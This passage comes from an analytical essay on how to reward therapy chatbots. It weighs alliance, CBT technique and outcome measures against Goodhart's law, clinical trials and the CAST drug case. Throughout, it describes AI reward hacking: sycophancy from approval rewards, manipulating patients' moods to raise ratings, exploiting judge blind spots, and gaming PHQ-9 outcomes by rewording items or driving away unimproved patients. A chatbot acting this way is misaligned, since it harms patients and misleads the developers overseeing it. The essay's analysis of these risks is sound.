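- **Recovery causes a good alliance:** chatbot's behaviour → alliance ← recovery
- **Something else causes both:** chatbot's behaviour → alliance ← patient's sociability → recovery

Alliance and recovery are correlated in all three diagrams. Training changes the chatbot's behaviour, so it can help patients only if a path of forward arrows leads from "chatbot's behaviour" to "recovery". Only the first diagram has such a path. In the other two, the arrows point into alliance from both sides, so the chatbot can improve alliance without affecting recovery.

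A hypothetical clinic with 200 patients illustrates the third diagram. Half the patients make friends easily, and they are more likely to like their therapist and to recover. Within each half, liking the therapist makes no difference to recovery.

| Patients | Report a good alliance | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who make friends easily | 80 | 60 |
| 100 who do not | 40 | 30 |

Of the 120 patients with a good alliance, 60 recover (50%), compared with 30 of the other 80 (37.5%). Suppose a charming chatbot takes over and all 200 patients report a good alliance. The proxy rises from 60% to 100%, but the number who recover stays at 90, although anyone who looked only at the earlier recovery rates would expect a better alliance to help.

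Before the chatbot arrived, a poor alliance rating identified patients who were likely to do badly and might need extra attention. Afterwards, everyone gave the same rating, so it could no longer identify these patients. A measure that is good for monitoring patients can therefore be a bad reward, and rewarding it can make it useless for monitoring.

In human therapy, the correlation of about .28 between alliance and outcome could come from any mixture of the three diagrams. A chatbot that raised alliance by one standard deviation might improve outcomes by 0.28 standard deviations if alliance caused all of the correlation, but would not improve them if alliance caused none of it.

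A system rewarded for what patients report can also raise its reward by influencing the patients. In a post on causal models of AI systems, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a person has to see a system's behaviour before judging it, so the behaviour can influence the person's judgement. A chatbot can raise its ratings by giving better therapy, or by changing the patient's mood or preferences so that the patient rates ordinary therapy more highly.

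In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that causal mistakes are harder to avoid than over-optimisation. He thinks limits on a system's power and regular checks can deal with regressional and extremal effects, but developers who misunderstand the causes will also misjudge which actions are cautious. A developer who believes that alliance heals, for example, would see a small increase in flattery as a safe improvement.

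### Rewarding warmth and approval

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else changes when a model becomes warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, and trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, all with checkable answers.

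Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and it was 11 points when they stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.

Training in general did not cause the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

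The result about sad users with false beliefs is the worrying one for therapy, because a depressed patient who says that everyone hates him may need a therapist who doubts it. But the study tested factual questions, not therapy, and its models learned by imitation, not from a reward. Its "warmth" was only a style of writing, not a full therapeutic alliance. Skilled therapists can disagree with a patient warmly, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm disagreement.

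A real product failed in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

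The update generally did well in tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the update's sycophancy, because it measured approval, which the new reward also pushed up. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy.

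Models were still sycophantic after that withdrawal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. Rewarding approval or repeat visits would therefore favour the sycophantic model, even though it made people less willing to repair a conflict.

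*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether a chatbot can improve people's lives by building a relationship with them. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, talked about themselves and claimed to have feelings and experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

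People with a friendlier version felt about 10 points more connected and understood, on a 100-point scale, than people with a colder one. They also felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their mood improved slightly more during each chat. But after four weeks their emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was no better. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05. Social health, which combined loneliness and social contact, showed no reliable difference either.

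Feeling understood resembles part of what alliance questionnaires measure, so this result is good evidence that a chatbot can raise such a measure without improving wellbeing. It is weaker evidence about therapy, because the participants came from the general population, where many had little distress to recover from, and the model was not being used to treat anyone. Wampold could also reply that the participants got a relationship but no explanation or plan, and that his theory doesn't predict that a relationship alone would be enough.

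Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a friendlier version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, one additional person will come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They associate this pattern with dependence.

### Rewarding technique

Rewards for technique can also fail. Without the safety penalty, TherapyGym's training made the chatbot slightly less safe. A chatbot can set an agenda, question a gloomy thought and assign homework without addressing a crisis the patient has mentioned.

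A chatbot can also fail more subtly, by using a technique that doesn't suit the patient. Suppose the woman who panics on trains begins a session by saying that her father died that morning. A good therapist would drop the plan for a practice journey. The CTRS items for understanding and pacing give a chatbot some reason to do the same, but the items for agenda, strategy and homework might still reward it for carrying on. Which response scored higher would depend on how well the judge recognised that the situation had changed. TherapyGym's simulated patients would rarely show when a technique doesn't fit, because their profiles follow CBT's theory.

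Barber and colleagues' two studies of human therapists are a reason for developers to test for rigid delivery, but the results conflict and can't show how much harm rewarding technique would cause.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

In a famous case, doctors harmed their patients by acting on a plausible mechanism. After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats, in which a chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled. These can turn into a fatal disturbance of rhythm. Leefmann (2021) recounts in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* that large studies had linked disturbed rhythms with 25% to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths. Doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives.

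The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that belief. The researchers checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to the drug or a placebo, so the proxy had responded in everyone they randomized. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped giving patients either drug. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of deaths and cardiac arrests, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

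The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. Heart damage may have caused both the extra beats and many of the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would not have prevented those deaths. The drugs presumably also did harm in some other way, since a useless drug would have left the death rate unchanged.

A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how good a proxy can look in such a case. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that within six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on a placebo. Among the patients the researchers could still test then, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug, which was true of its effect on heart rhythm.

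Experts had disagreed about the theory before the drugs came into wide use. Leefmann, following the philosopher Bennett Holman, describes a conference at which the American drug regulator and the manufacturers tried to decide what evidence new heart-rhythm drugs would need. Trials could count deaths or, more cheaply, extra beats. The experts there disagreed considerably, and even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. But the cardiologist who led the panel had drug companies' support, and he prevented critical discussion of the theory. The regulator accepted extra beats as the measure, and doctors got the impression that the experts agreed.

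A developer who picks one school's rating scale and calls it "clinically validated" could give the same false impression. CAST is a warning about how to handle a disputed mechanism, but it doesn't show how often such mechanisms fail, because people remember it for how bad the result was. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that even within cardiology, doctors have since applied the result too broadly, to patients quite unlike those in the trial.

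The placebo group was essential because a doctor treating heart patients would have seen the extra beats disappear and could easily have blamed any deaths on the disease. Developers of a therapy chatbot could similarly blame depression if some patients got worse, since depressed people sometimes get worse even under good treatment.

### When a rough proxy helps

Developers can reply that no proxy is perfect and that mild optimisation of a roughly right one often helps. TherapyGym's untrained chatbot was so poor at CBT that almost any sensible reward might have improved it. Optimising a proxy whose only fault is random error can also still lead to improvement.

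This reply is right if the proxy causes some of the benefit. If the theory is simply wrong, mild optimisation limits the harm but doesn't help patients. In the ten-unit model, if the specific-factors theory is true, moving even one unit from technique to alliance makes patients worse off.

If the theory is only incomplete, whether more warmth helps depends on how warm the chatbot already is. Under the joint theory, a cold chatbot with 2 units on alliance gains from more warmth, while one that already has 6 loses. Many chatbots may no longer be cold. On Kirk and colleagues' scale from −1 to +1, the appeal of friendliness peaked at about 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 was already at 0.28. The scale doesn't measure how much friendliness would be best for patients, but a developer should not assume that a general-purpose chatbot has too little.

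How hard the system optimises also matters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the danger as leaving the range of typical outputs, where the proxy and the goal are correlated. Suppose that one in every 1,000 replies a chatbot might write exploits a blind spot in the judge, so that it gets the top score but harms the patient. If the chatbot writes ten replies and sends the one with the highest score, it will send a harmful one about 1% of the time. If it chooses from 5,000, it will do so more than 99% of the time, although neither the judge nor the chatbot has changed. Some researchers therefore propose limiting optimisation itself, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists works that do so.

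The size of the judge's worst errors matters as well as how often it makes them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, so very large ones are extremely rare, optimising the proxy works less well than it seems to but does little harm. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than equally large differences in the goal, then among the highest-scoring options a higher score tends to mean a worse result.

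Developers would struggle to tell which of these cases they were in by checking ordinary replies. If one reply in 1,000 exploits the judge, a clinician who reads 200 randomly chosen replies has an 82% chance of seeing none that do. The clinician and the judge could agree closely on all 200, and training could still lead the model to the replies on which they would disagree most.

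## Have trials of AI therapists shown which theory to reward?

A clinician can judge from a chatbot's replies whether they look like good therapy, but not whether they make anyone better. Randomised trials can show that, and researchers have now run several with AI therapists. Most tested whether a chatbot helps at all. Whether a trial also shows why it helps depends on what the comparison group received. To separate the theories cleanly, the groups must differ in either warmth or technique, but not both.

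### Better than waiting

In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a generative language model. They randomly assigned 210 adults to use it or join a waiting list. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than waiting did. Depression scores fell by about 6 points in four weeks with Therabot and by less than 3 on the waiting list. Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with human therapists.

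Supporters of each theory can claim this result. Heinz and colleagues say that chatbots like theirs should combine "evidence-based techniques" with "nonspecific factors", so a defender of technique can credit the exercises and Wampold can credit the alliance. Therabot also gave its users attention and a reason to expect improvement, while people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing yet. In the ten-unit model, a chatbot that puts 5 units into alliance and 5 into technique produces a benefit of 2.24 under all three theories, and a waiting list produces 0, so the trial can't favour any of them.

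Pooling trials gives a firmer estimate of the benefit but doesn't remove this problem. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* is a recent meta-analysis. In ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control conditions. In eight studies with 1,161 participants, they reduced anxiety by only 0.03 standard deviations more, which is indistinguishable from zero.

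The result for anxiety is a problem for people who credit therapy's benefits to specific techniques. All four treatments that DeRubeis and colleagues listed as superior are for anxiety disorders or closely related conditions, so chatbots that delivered CBT's techniques well should help with anxiety at least as much as with depression. But those four treatments rely heavily on exposure or on methods designed for one disorder, and a chatbot that helps people write down their worries may offer neither.

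Trials of chatbots built on language models are still scarce. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a review published in August 2026, found ten studies in which such models supported treatment. Only four were prospective, meaning they collected new data as people used the system. Even if these models work better than older, scripted chatbots, the comparison won't show why, because a language model can improve both a chatbot's sympathy and its exercises.

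### Compared with ChatGPT, or with a book

A better comparison gives both groups something to talk to. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta and colleagues (2026) tested ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy. It asks users about their problem and expectations, then guides them towards a small step that would improve things. The researchers randomly assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment. People in the two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

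Both chatbots reduced depression compared with no treatment. On the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the advantage was 2.7 points for ChatMind and 2.5 for ChatGPT, or 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations. The difference of 0.03 standard deviations between the two chatbots was not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to establish a Dodo bird verdict for chatbots, though its result looks like one. The plausible range runs from an advantage of 0.46 for ChatMind to one of 0.39 for ChatGPT. Because this was a pilot study, Kuta and colleagues had chosen their minimum group size to detect a very large effect of 1.24. The width of the range implies that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the chatbots only if it was about 0.6 or larger. If ChatGPT had done nothing and ChatMind's whole benefit of 0.47 had come from its method, the trial would have missed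 the difference roughly 40% of the time.

ChatGPT is also a poor control for therapy without technique. Participants were asked to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, and a general-purpose model may well use techniques such as suggesting that someone test a gloomy prediction. The two groups also received different amounts of treatment. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format. A larger trial with the same design could show a developer which product to use, but not whether that product did better because of its method or because it was easier to access.

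Other researchers have compared a chatbot with something to read. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a scoping review, describes a two-week trial in which Woebot, a chatbot that delivers CBT, reduced depressive symptoms by 0.44 standard deviations more than a self-help e-book did. This suggests that conversation adds something to information, which could be company or help with applying the techniques.

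A much longer trial found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States either a chatbot or a monthly children's book. After a year, the two groups' anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points and their depression scores by 0.23. The plausible ranges rule out an average benefit of more than about one point on either questionnaire.

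This counts against the idea that access to a responsive chatbot is enough to improve mental health, but we can learn little from it about the theories of therapy. The chatbot appears to be Rosie, which answers health questions and does not offer therapy, according to FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*. The participants may also have had little distress to relieve. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot trial with 30 mothers, both groups had low scores for mental health problems from the start.

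### The same course, with and without sympathy

A Japanese trial came closer to isolating the effect of one ingredient. Mirai So and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, randomly assigned 1,187 adults to one of two versions of an online CBT course or to a waiting list. Both versions had six weekly sessions, with a video lesson and an exercise in which participants wrote down a troubling thought and re-examined it.

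In one version, the software responded to what people wrote. An animated character offered sympathy with a matching expression, and separate messages advised users how to improve their entries, for example when someone had written a feeling in the space for a thought. In the other version, the character kept a neutral face and made remarks such as "Uh-huh". Participants knew only that they were using "the latest technology", not which version they had.

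| | With feedback | Without feedback | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 score at the start | 8.79 | 8.73 | 8.81 |
| Average score at week 7 | 7.90 | 7.75 | 8.28 |
| Average score three months later | 7.37 | 7.17 | 7.86 |
| Attended at least three of six sessions | 47.5% | 39.8% | – |

The feedback kept more people doing the exercise. By the sixth week, a little over 40% of the group with feedback were still doing it, compared with about 30% of the group without. But the feedback didn't reduce their depression. The published ranges imply that it improved the average score three months later by about 0.4 points at most, although many people had dropped out by then, which makes the estimate less reliable.

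A developer who rewarded weekly participation would have chosen the version with feedback, but its users would have been no less depressed than users of the version without it. The same problem arises with Kirk and colleagues' friendlier chatbots if the reward is based on whether users feel understood.

The trial is weaker evidence against the common-factors theory. Neither version of the course did reliably better than the waiting list, and getting people to do more of a course that barely helps can't be expected to cure them. Most participants had mild symptoms. The software was also primitive by today's standards. It chose its messages by comparing entries with 28,718 earlier records, and the trial appears to date from 2015, judging by its ethics approval number. Wampold could reasonably deny that interacting with a cartoon character that looks sad counts as a relationship.

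So and colleagues suspect that sympathy, more than advice, kept people in the course. Users who received a sympathetic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of taking part in every later week, while the link with advice was weaker and not statistically significant. But nobody randomised the two kinds of message separately. Users received either kind only if they did the exercise, so those who received sympathy may already have been keen. Advice often went to people who had filled in the form wrongly, who may already have been struggling with the course.

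They also found that, among people with at least mild symptoms, fewer of those who attended three or more sessions in the feedback group than of those on the waiting list scored 10 or higher three months later. At week 7, however, only the group without feedback had done better than the waiting list on that measure. These analyses compare people who persisted with a course to everyone on the waiting list who had symptoms, including those who would have given up, so randomisation no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

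### Compared with human therapists

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) reports a trial in which distressed university students in Israel used an AI platform called Kai, attended face-to-face group therapy or stayed on a waiting list for 12 weeks. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), the trial included 995 students. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, the AI group ended 2.17 points below the therapy group and 2.15 points below the waiting list.

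Those two gaps are almost identical, so the students in group therapy ended up about as anxious as those who received nothing. For anxiety, then, the AI outperformed a human treatment that wasn't working. Group therapy may have helped a little with wellbeing, where the AI led group therapy by 5.7 points and the waiting list by 9.2.

Even a clear win over effective therapists would be hard to interpret. Students used the AI individually but met with therapists in groups. They could open the app whenever they liked, and used it for an average of 83 minutes a week. Kai also has a human support team on call day and night, according to a news release on EurekAlert! Any of these differences could have lowered anxiety.

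Many students were also missing from the later results. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* describes a trial with the same design and setting but counts 977 students. It reports that 64.4% of them completed the three-month follow-up.

Trials in which a chatbot does as well as a human therapist are just as hard to interpret. The scoping review of treatments for young people describes another trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as much as a CBT group led by a clinician. Since both used CBT, a defender of technique could say that the technique caused the improvement and the human was unnecessary. A defender of common factors could reply that people form an alliance with chatbots too, as Therabot's users reported.

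Limbic, a British company that makes AI for mental health care, ran a trial that measured technique directly. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, gave 227 people a live session with one of three therapists: a general-purpose language model, the same model with Limbic's "cognitive layer" for clinical reasoning, or a licensed CBT therapist. 22 expert clinicians scored the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing which kind of therapist each came from. The models with the layer scored 43% higher than the models alone and also outscored the human therapists.

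According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), each participant had a single session by text. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how human therapists perform over a full course of treatment, or when they can see and hear a patient.

A larger problem is that the main outcome was a CTRS score. As with TherapyGym, a high score shows that experts recognise the conversations as good CBT, but it doesn't show that patients got better. The participants' ratings also suggest some caution, because they rated the AI and human therapists about equally, while clinicians saw a clear difference.

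### Correlations for both camps

Limbic looked for a link between CBT and recovery outside the randomised trial. Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used the company's app in ordinary life. Of the users with the most exposure to the cognitive layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. According to a blog post about the study, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026), only about 800 of the users had tracked their symptoms.

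The difference is large, but users largely determined their own exposure to the layer. It is most active during structured therapy sessions and does little during open conversation, so the people with the most exposure were those who sat through structured sessions. They may have been more motivated or less ill. Some were also seeing human therapists in the National Health Service, which could account for part of their recovery. Limbic's staff built the layer and analyzed the data, so they have an interest in the answer, but the results would be ambiguous whoever had produced them.

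The Israeli trial found a similar correlation that favors the other camp. Among students who used the AI, those who rated it as warmer, more empathic and more professional used it more, and those who used it more improved more. The estimated effect of alliance on symptoms through engagement is the product of these two links, 0.31 × 0.58, or about 0.18. Students were randomly assigned to the AI, but their ratings of it were not randomized, so a student who was already feeling better might both rate the AI more highly and keep using it.

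More use doesn't always go with better health, either. In the trial with new mothers, heavier users of the chatbot slept longer but were more anxious. Perhaps anxious people asked more questions, or the answers gave them more to worry about. A developer relying on this trial might limit engagement, even though the students' data would support rewarding it.

Developers can therefore cite the Limbic study to justify rewarding CBT, or the study of Israeli students to justify rewarding the alliance. Both correlations have the same weaknesses that have kept researchers arguing about human therapists for decades.

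### Varying warmth and technique separately

With a chatbot, researchers can rewrite the sympathetic parts of a reply without changing the exercise, or the reverse. This experiment isn't possible with a human therapist, who can't become colder on request while keeping everything else the same.

Researchers already have most of the tools for comparing the theories, including Kirk and colleagues' adjustable friendliness, Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer rewrites and TherapyGym's training in CBT. The Japanese program had separate functions for sympathy and advice, but So and colleagues gave one group both functions and the other neither, so their trial couldn't separate the effects of the two.

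The theories would predict different results if researchers varied alliance and technique separately. Suppose a chatbot has 1 unit of each, and raising one doesn't require lowering the other. All three formulas then give a benefit of 1. If researchers raise alliance alone to 4 units, the benefit doubles under the common-factors theory and stays the same under the other two. If they instead raise technique alone to 4 units, the benefit doubles only under the specific-factors theory.

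Trials with chatbots also avoid some of the problems of trials with human therapists. Every patient in a group can have the same therapist, so a few gifted therapists can't distort the result. Patients don't have to know which version they have. A chatbot's effort doesn't depend on which treatment its supervisor prefers, although researchers can still write worse instructions for the one they dislike. Giving some people a neutral chatbot is easier to justify than giving them a bad relationship with a therapist, provided that the chatbot still responds properly in a crisis.

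However, warmth and technique will never separate perfectly. Warmth can interfere with technique, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer models made more factual errors, and a warmer therapist might also be slower to question a patient's beliefs. Technique can also convey warmth. If a chatbot asks the woman who panics on trains whether she got past the second station this week, it is following up on her homework, but she may take the question as a sign that it was listening. Researchers would have to check that each change had affected only what they meant to change. An AI judge might not be able to detect this, since the one in Tahir's study gave closely related scores for empathy and technique.

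An alliance includes the patient's agreement to the tasks of therapy as well as warmth, and a chatbot with no method has few tasks to propose. An experiment that varied only the friendliness of the replies would test the bond between patient and chatbot, but not the explanation and plan that Wampold also thinks patients need.

A machine's warmth may also work differently from a person's because, as Herbener and Damholdt argue, patients may not believe it is sincere. Even if extra warmth from a chatbot had no effect, human warmth could still matter a great deal, so the experiment might not help settle the old dispute. The result would still be useful to developers, who need to know what makes a chatbot's patients better and can't learn that from trials with human therapists.

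## Can measured outcomes replace a theory in the reward?

Developers who can't tell whether warmth or technique helps patients could use an outcome reward and let the chatbot learn a method by working with real patients. In the ten-unit model, training on the patient's actual benefit would put all ten units into alliance if the common-factors theory is true, all ten into technique if the specific-factors theory is true, and five into each if the joint theory is true. The developer would get the best result possible in each case without knowing which theory was right.

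An outcome reward might also lead a chatbot to good methods that its developers never thought to reward. Something like this has happened with AI tutors, as described below. But outcome rewards require many patients and a long wait for results, and the ways around those problems tend to require a theory again.

### How many patients does it take?

The reward could depend on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often a patient has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. A developer who waits eight weeks for each set of scores can update the chatbot about six times a year. By comparison, TherapyGym's training with simulated patients took only a few hours.

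TherapyGym could also compare several conversations with the same simulated patient, but a real patient can't go through the same eight weeks several times. So the developer has to compare different patients, whose lives differ in many ways unrelated to the chatbot.

People also get better or worse without treatment. *Depression Symptom Trajectories and Associated Risk Factors among Adolescents in Chile* reports that teenagers' depression scores fell by 0.22 standard deviations a year, although the programme being tested had no meaningful effect. A reward for every fall in score would have credited a useless chatbot with that improvement. Randomly assigning patients to two versions of a chatbot solves this part of the problem, because changes over time affect both groups equally on average, but it doesn't remove the variation between individuals.

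That variation is large. In *Patient-reported outcome measures in community mental health teams*, patients' final PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Suppose one version of a chatbot lowers the average final score by 1 point more than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs this many patients for each version:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8.6² ÷ 1² ≈ 1,160

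Halving the difference quadruples the number:

| True difference between versions | Patients needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 129 |
| 2 points | 290 |
| 1 point | 1,160 |
| 0.5 points | 4,640 |

With a 1-point difference, the choice of version explains only about 0.3% of the variation in final scores. If initial and final scores correlated at .5, adjusting for initial scores would let the developer use a quarter fewer patients. Reinforcement learning also doesn't need every comparison to be statistically significant, since random errors in different updates partly cancel out. But it has to choose among far more than two versions. A company with millions of users could probably find enough patients, though it would still have to wait for their final scores.

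### Which reply deserves the credit?

A chatbot that sends a patient 30 replies a week will have sent 240 after eight weeks, and the developer will have one change in the patient's score to explain. A question the chatbot asked in week three may have caused the change, or the patient may have found a job.

The simplest solution is to give every reply the same credit. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues did this when they trained an AI mathematics tutor in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), but their conversations had at most 16 turns. With 240 replies, it is hard to tell which ones helped. If one kind of remark lowers the final PHQ-9 score by 0.1 points, detecting that effect takes 100 times as many patients as detecting a 1-point difference, or about 116,000 for each version.

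Developers could score replies one at a time instead, but then they need a theory of which replies help. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes the same trade-off in education, where frequent rewards are easier for a model to learn from but easier to game, and delayed outcomes are noisy but closer to what students actually learn.

### Lower scores without recovery

A patient's PHQ-9 score can fall for reasons other than recovery, and a chatbot rewarded for lower scores may learn to exploit them. One such reason is a change in how the questions are worded. *Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools* found that practitioners in England's National Health Service often shortened the questions when they read them aloud. One practitioner reduced the item about feeling bad about yourself, or that you are a failure or have let your family down, to "feeling bad about yourself".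 That practitioner may have been short of time, but a chatbot that administered its own questionnaire could learn which wordings produce the lowest scores.

Patients may also give answers that make them look better. In *Cognitive testing of the PHQ-9 for depression screening*, nine pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya were reluctant to report one symptom because it would mean admitting they had failed in their duties as wives and mothers. A patient who has grown fond of a chatbot might be similarly reluctant to tell it the treatment isn't working.

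Repeating a questionnaire can change the answers too. According to *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, people often report more distress the first time they are asked than later, for no apparent reason. However, *Longitudinal validation of the Maudsley 3-item visual analogue scale (M3VAS)* found no significant drift in healthy volunteers' PHQ-9 scores over four weeks, although healthy people have few symptoms to over-report.

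It isn't always clear whether a changed answer on a questionnaire counts as recovery. Depressed people tend to judge themselves harshly, and Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues (2019), in *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect*, ask whether trials should allow for patients reappraising their own condition. Suppose a patient sleeps and eats as badly as before but has stopped calling herself a failure. A CBT therapist might count this as the change the treatment was meant to produce, while a sceptic might say she has only changed how she fills in the questionnaire.

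Many patients also never fill in the final form. In the community teams, only 32 of 245 did. Those 32 had initial scores similar to the other patients', but that doesn't show that the two groups had similar outcomes. *Effective components of feedback from Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM)* cites an estimate that 40% to 60% of young patients stop treatment early, many of them probably because they don't think it is helping.

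A chatbot rewarded for patients' average improvement can increase its reward by driving away the patients it isn't helping. Suppose that half of 100 patients improve by 8 points and the other half don't improve at all, for an average of 4. If 30 of those who haven't improved leave before the final questionnaire, the average among the remaining 70 rises to 5.7. The developer could count everyone who leaves as unimproved, but that would reward the chatbot for keeping people answering questionnaires, including people who would be better off with a human therapist. Having someone independent of the chatbot contact every patient would be safer but cost more.

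### Choosing the outcome

Even with perfect measurement, developers would have to decide what to measure. If the reward counts panic attacks, the chatbot can succeed with the woman who panics on trains by persuading her to stop taking them. If it measures how well she functions, the chatbot succeeds only if she travels. If it measures relapse, the developer must wait a year or more to see whether the attacks return. If it measures progress towards her own goals, success might mean visiting her sister by train, even if she is frightened all the way. Her own goals may be the best measure for her, but they are hard to compare with another patient's, and the chatbot could steer her towards easier ones.

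In real data, too, whether a treatment appears to help can depend on which outcome is measured. Among the 32 patients in the community teams who completed the final measures, the average PHQ-9 score fell from 16.8 to 12.6 and patients rated their day-to-day functioning as better, but wellbeing scores did not change significantly. According to *Are you bothered?*, most common mental health questionnaires ask whether a symptom occurs and rarely ask what the person thinks of it. Someone who sleeps five hours a night and doesn't mind gets the same score as someone who is in despair about it.

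Choosing whether to reward fewer symptoms or a fuller life is partly a value judgment. But a developer who measures symptoms at week eight because they are quick to measure is also making a causal claim, that patients who have improved by then will stay well and live better. Rewarding symptom reduction would also slightly favour CBT, because its small lead in the Ottawa meta-analysis was on symptoms and not reliably on wellbeing.

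### Predicting the long term from early measures

Economists who study schools or job training face the same delay, and some use early results to predict later ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a single forecast. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their early measures, but not yet the long-term outcome. The second comes from older records and includes both early measures and long-term outcomes, but not which treatment people had.

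Let *S* stand for a person's early measures, *X* for background facts such as age and initial severity, and *Y* for the long-term outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome of people in the older records who had the same *S* and *X*:

index(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*] in the older records

If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average indexes:

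effect = E[index | treated] − E[index | untreated]

Suppose that in a clinic's old records, each extra point on the PHQ-9 at week four goes with 0.5 extra points a year later, and each extra day a week spent with other people goes with 0.8 fewer. A new chatbot lowers the week-four score by 2 points and adds half a day a week with other people. The index predicts that patients will score 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 points lower after a year, and the developer has this forecast after a month.

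Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. Their estimate from the first six quarters of data was close to the programme's measured effect over nine years, and the standard error for employment was 35% smaller.

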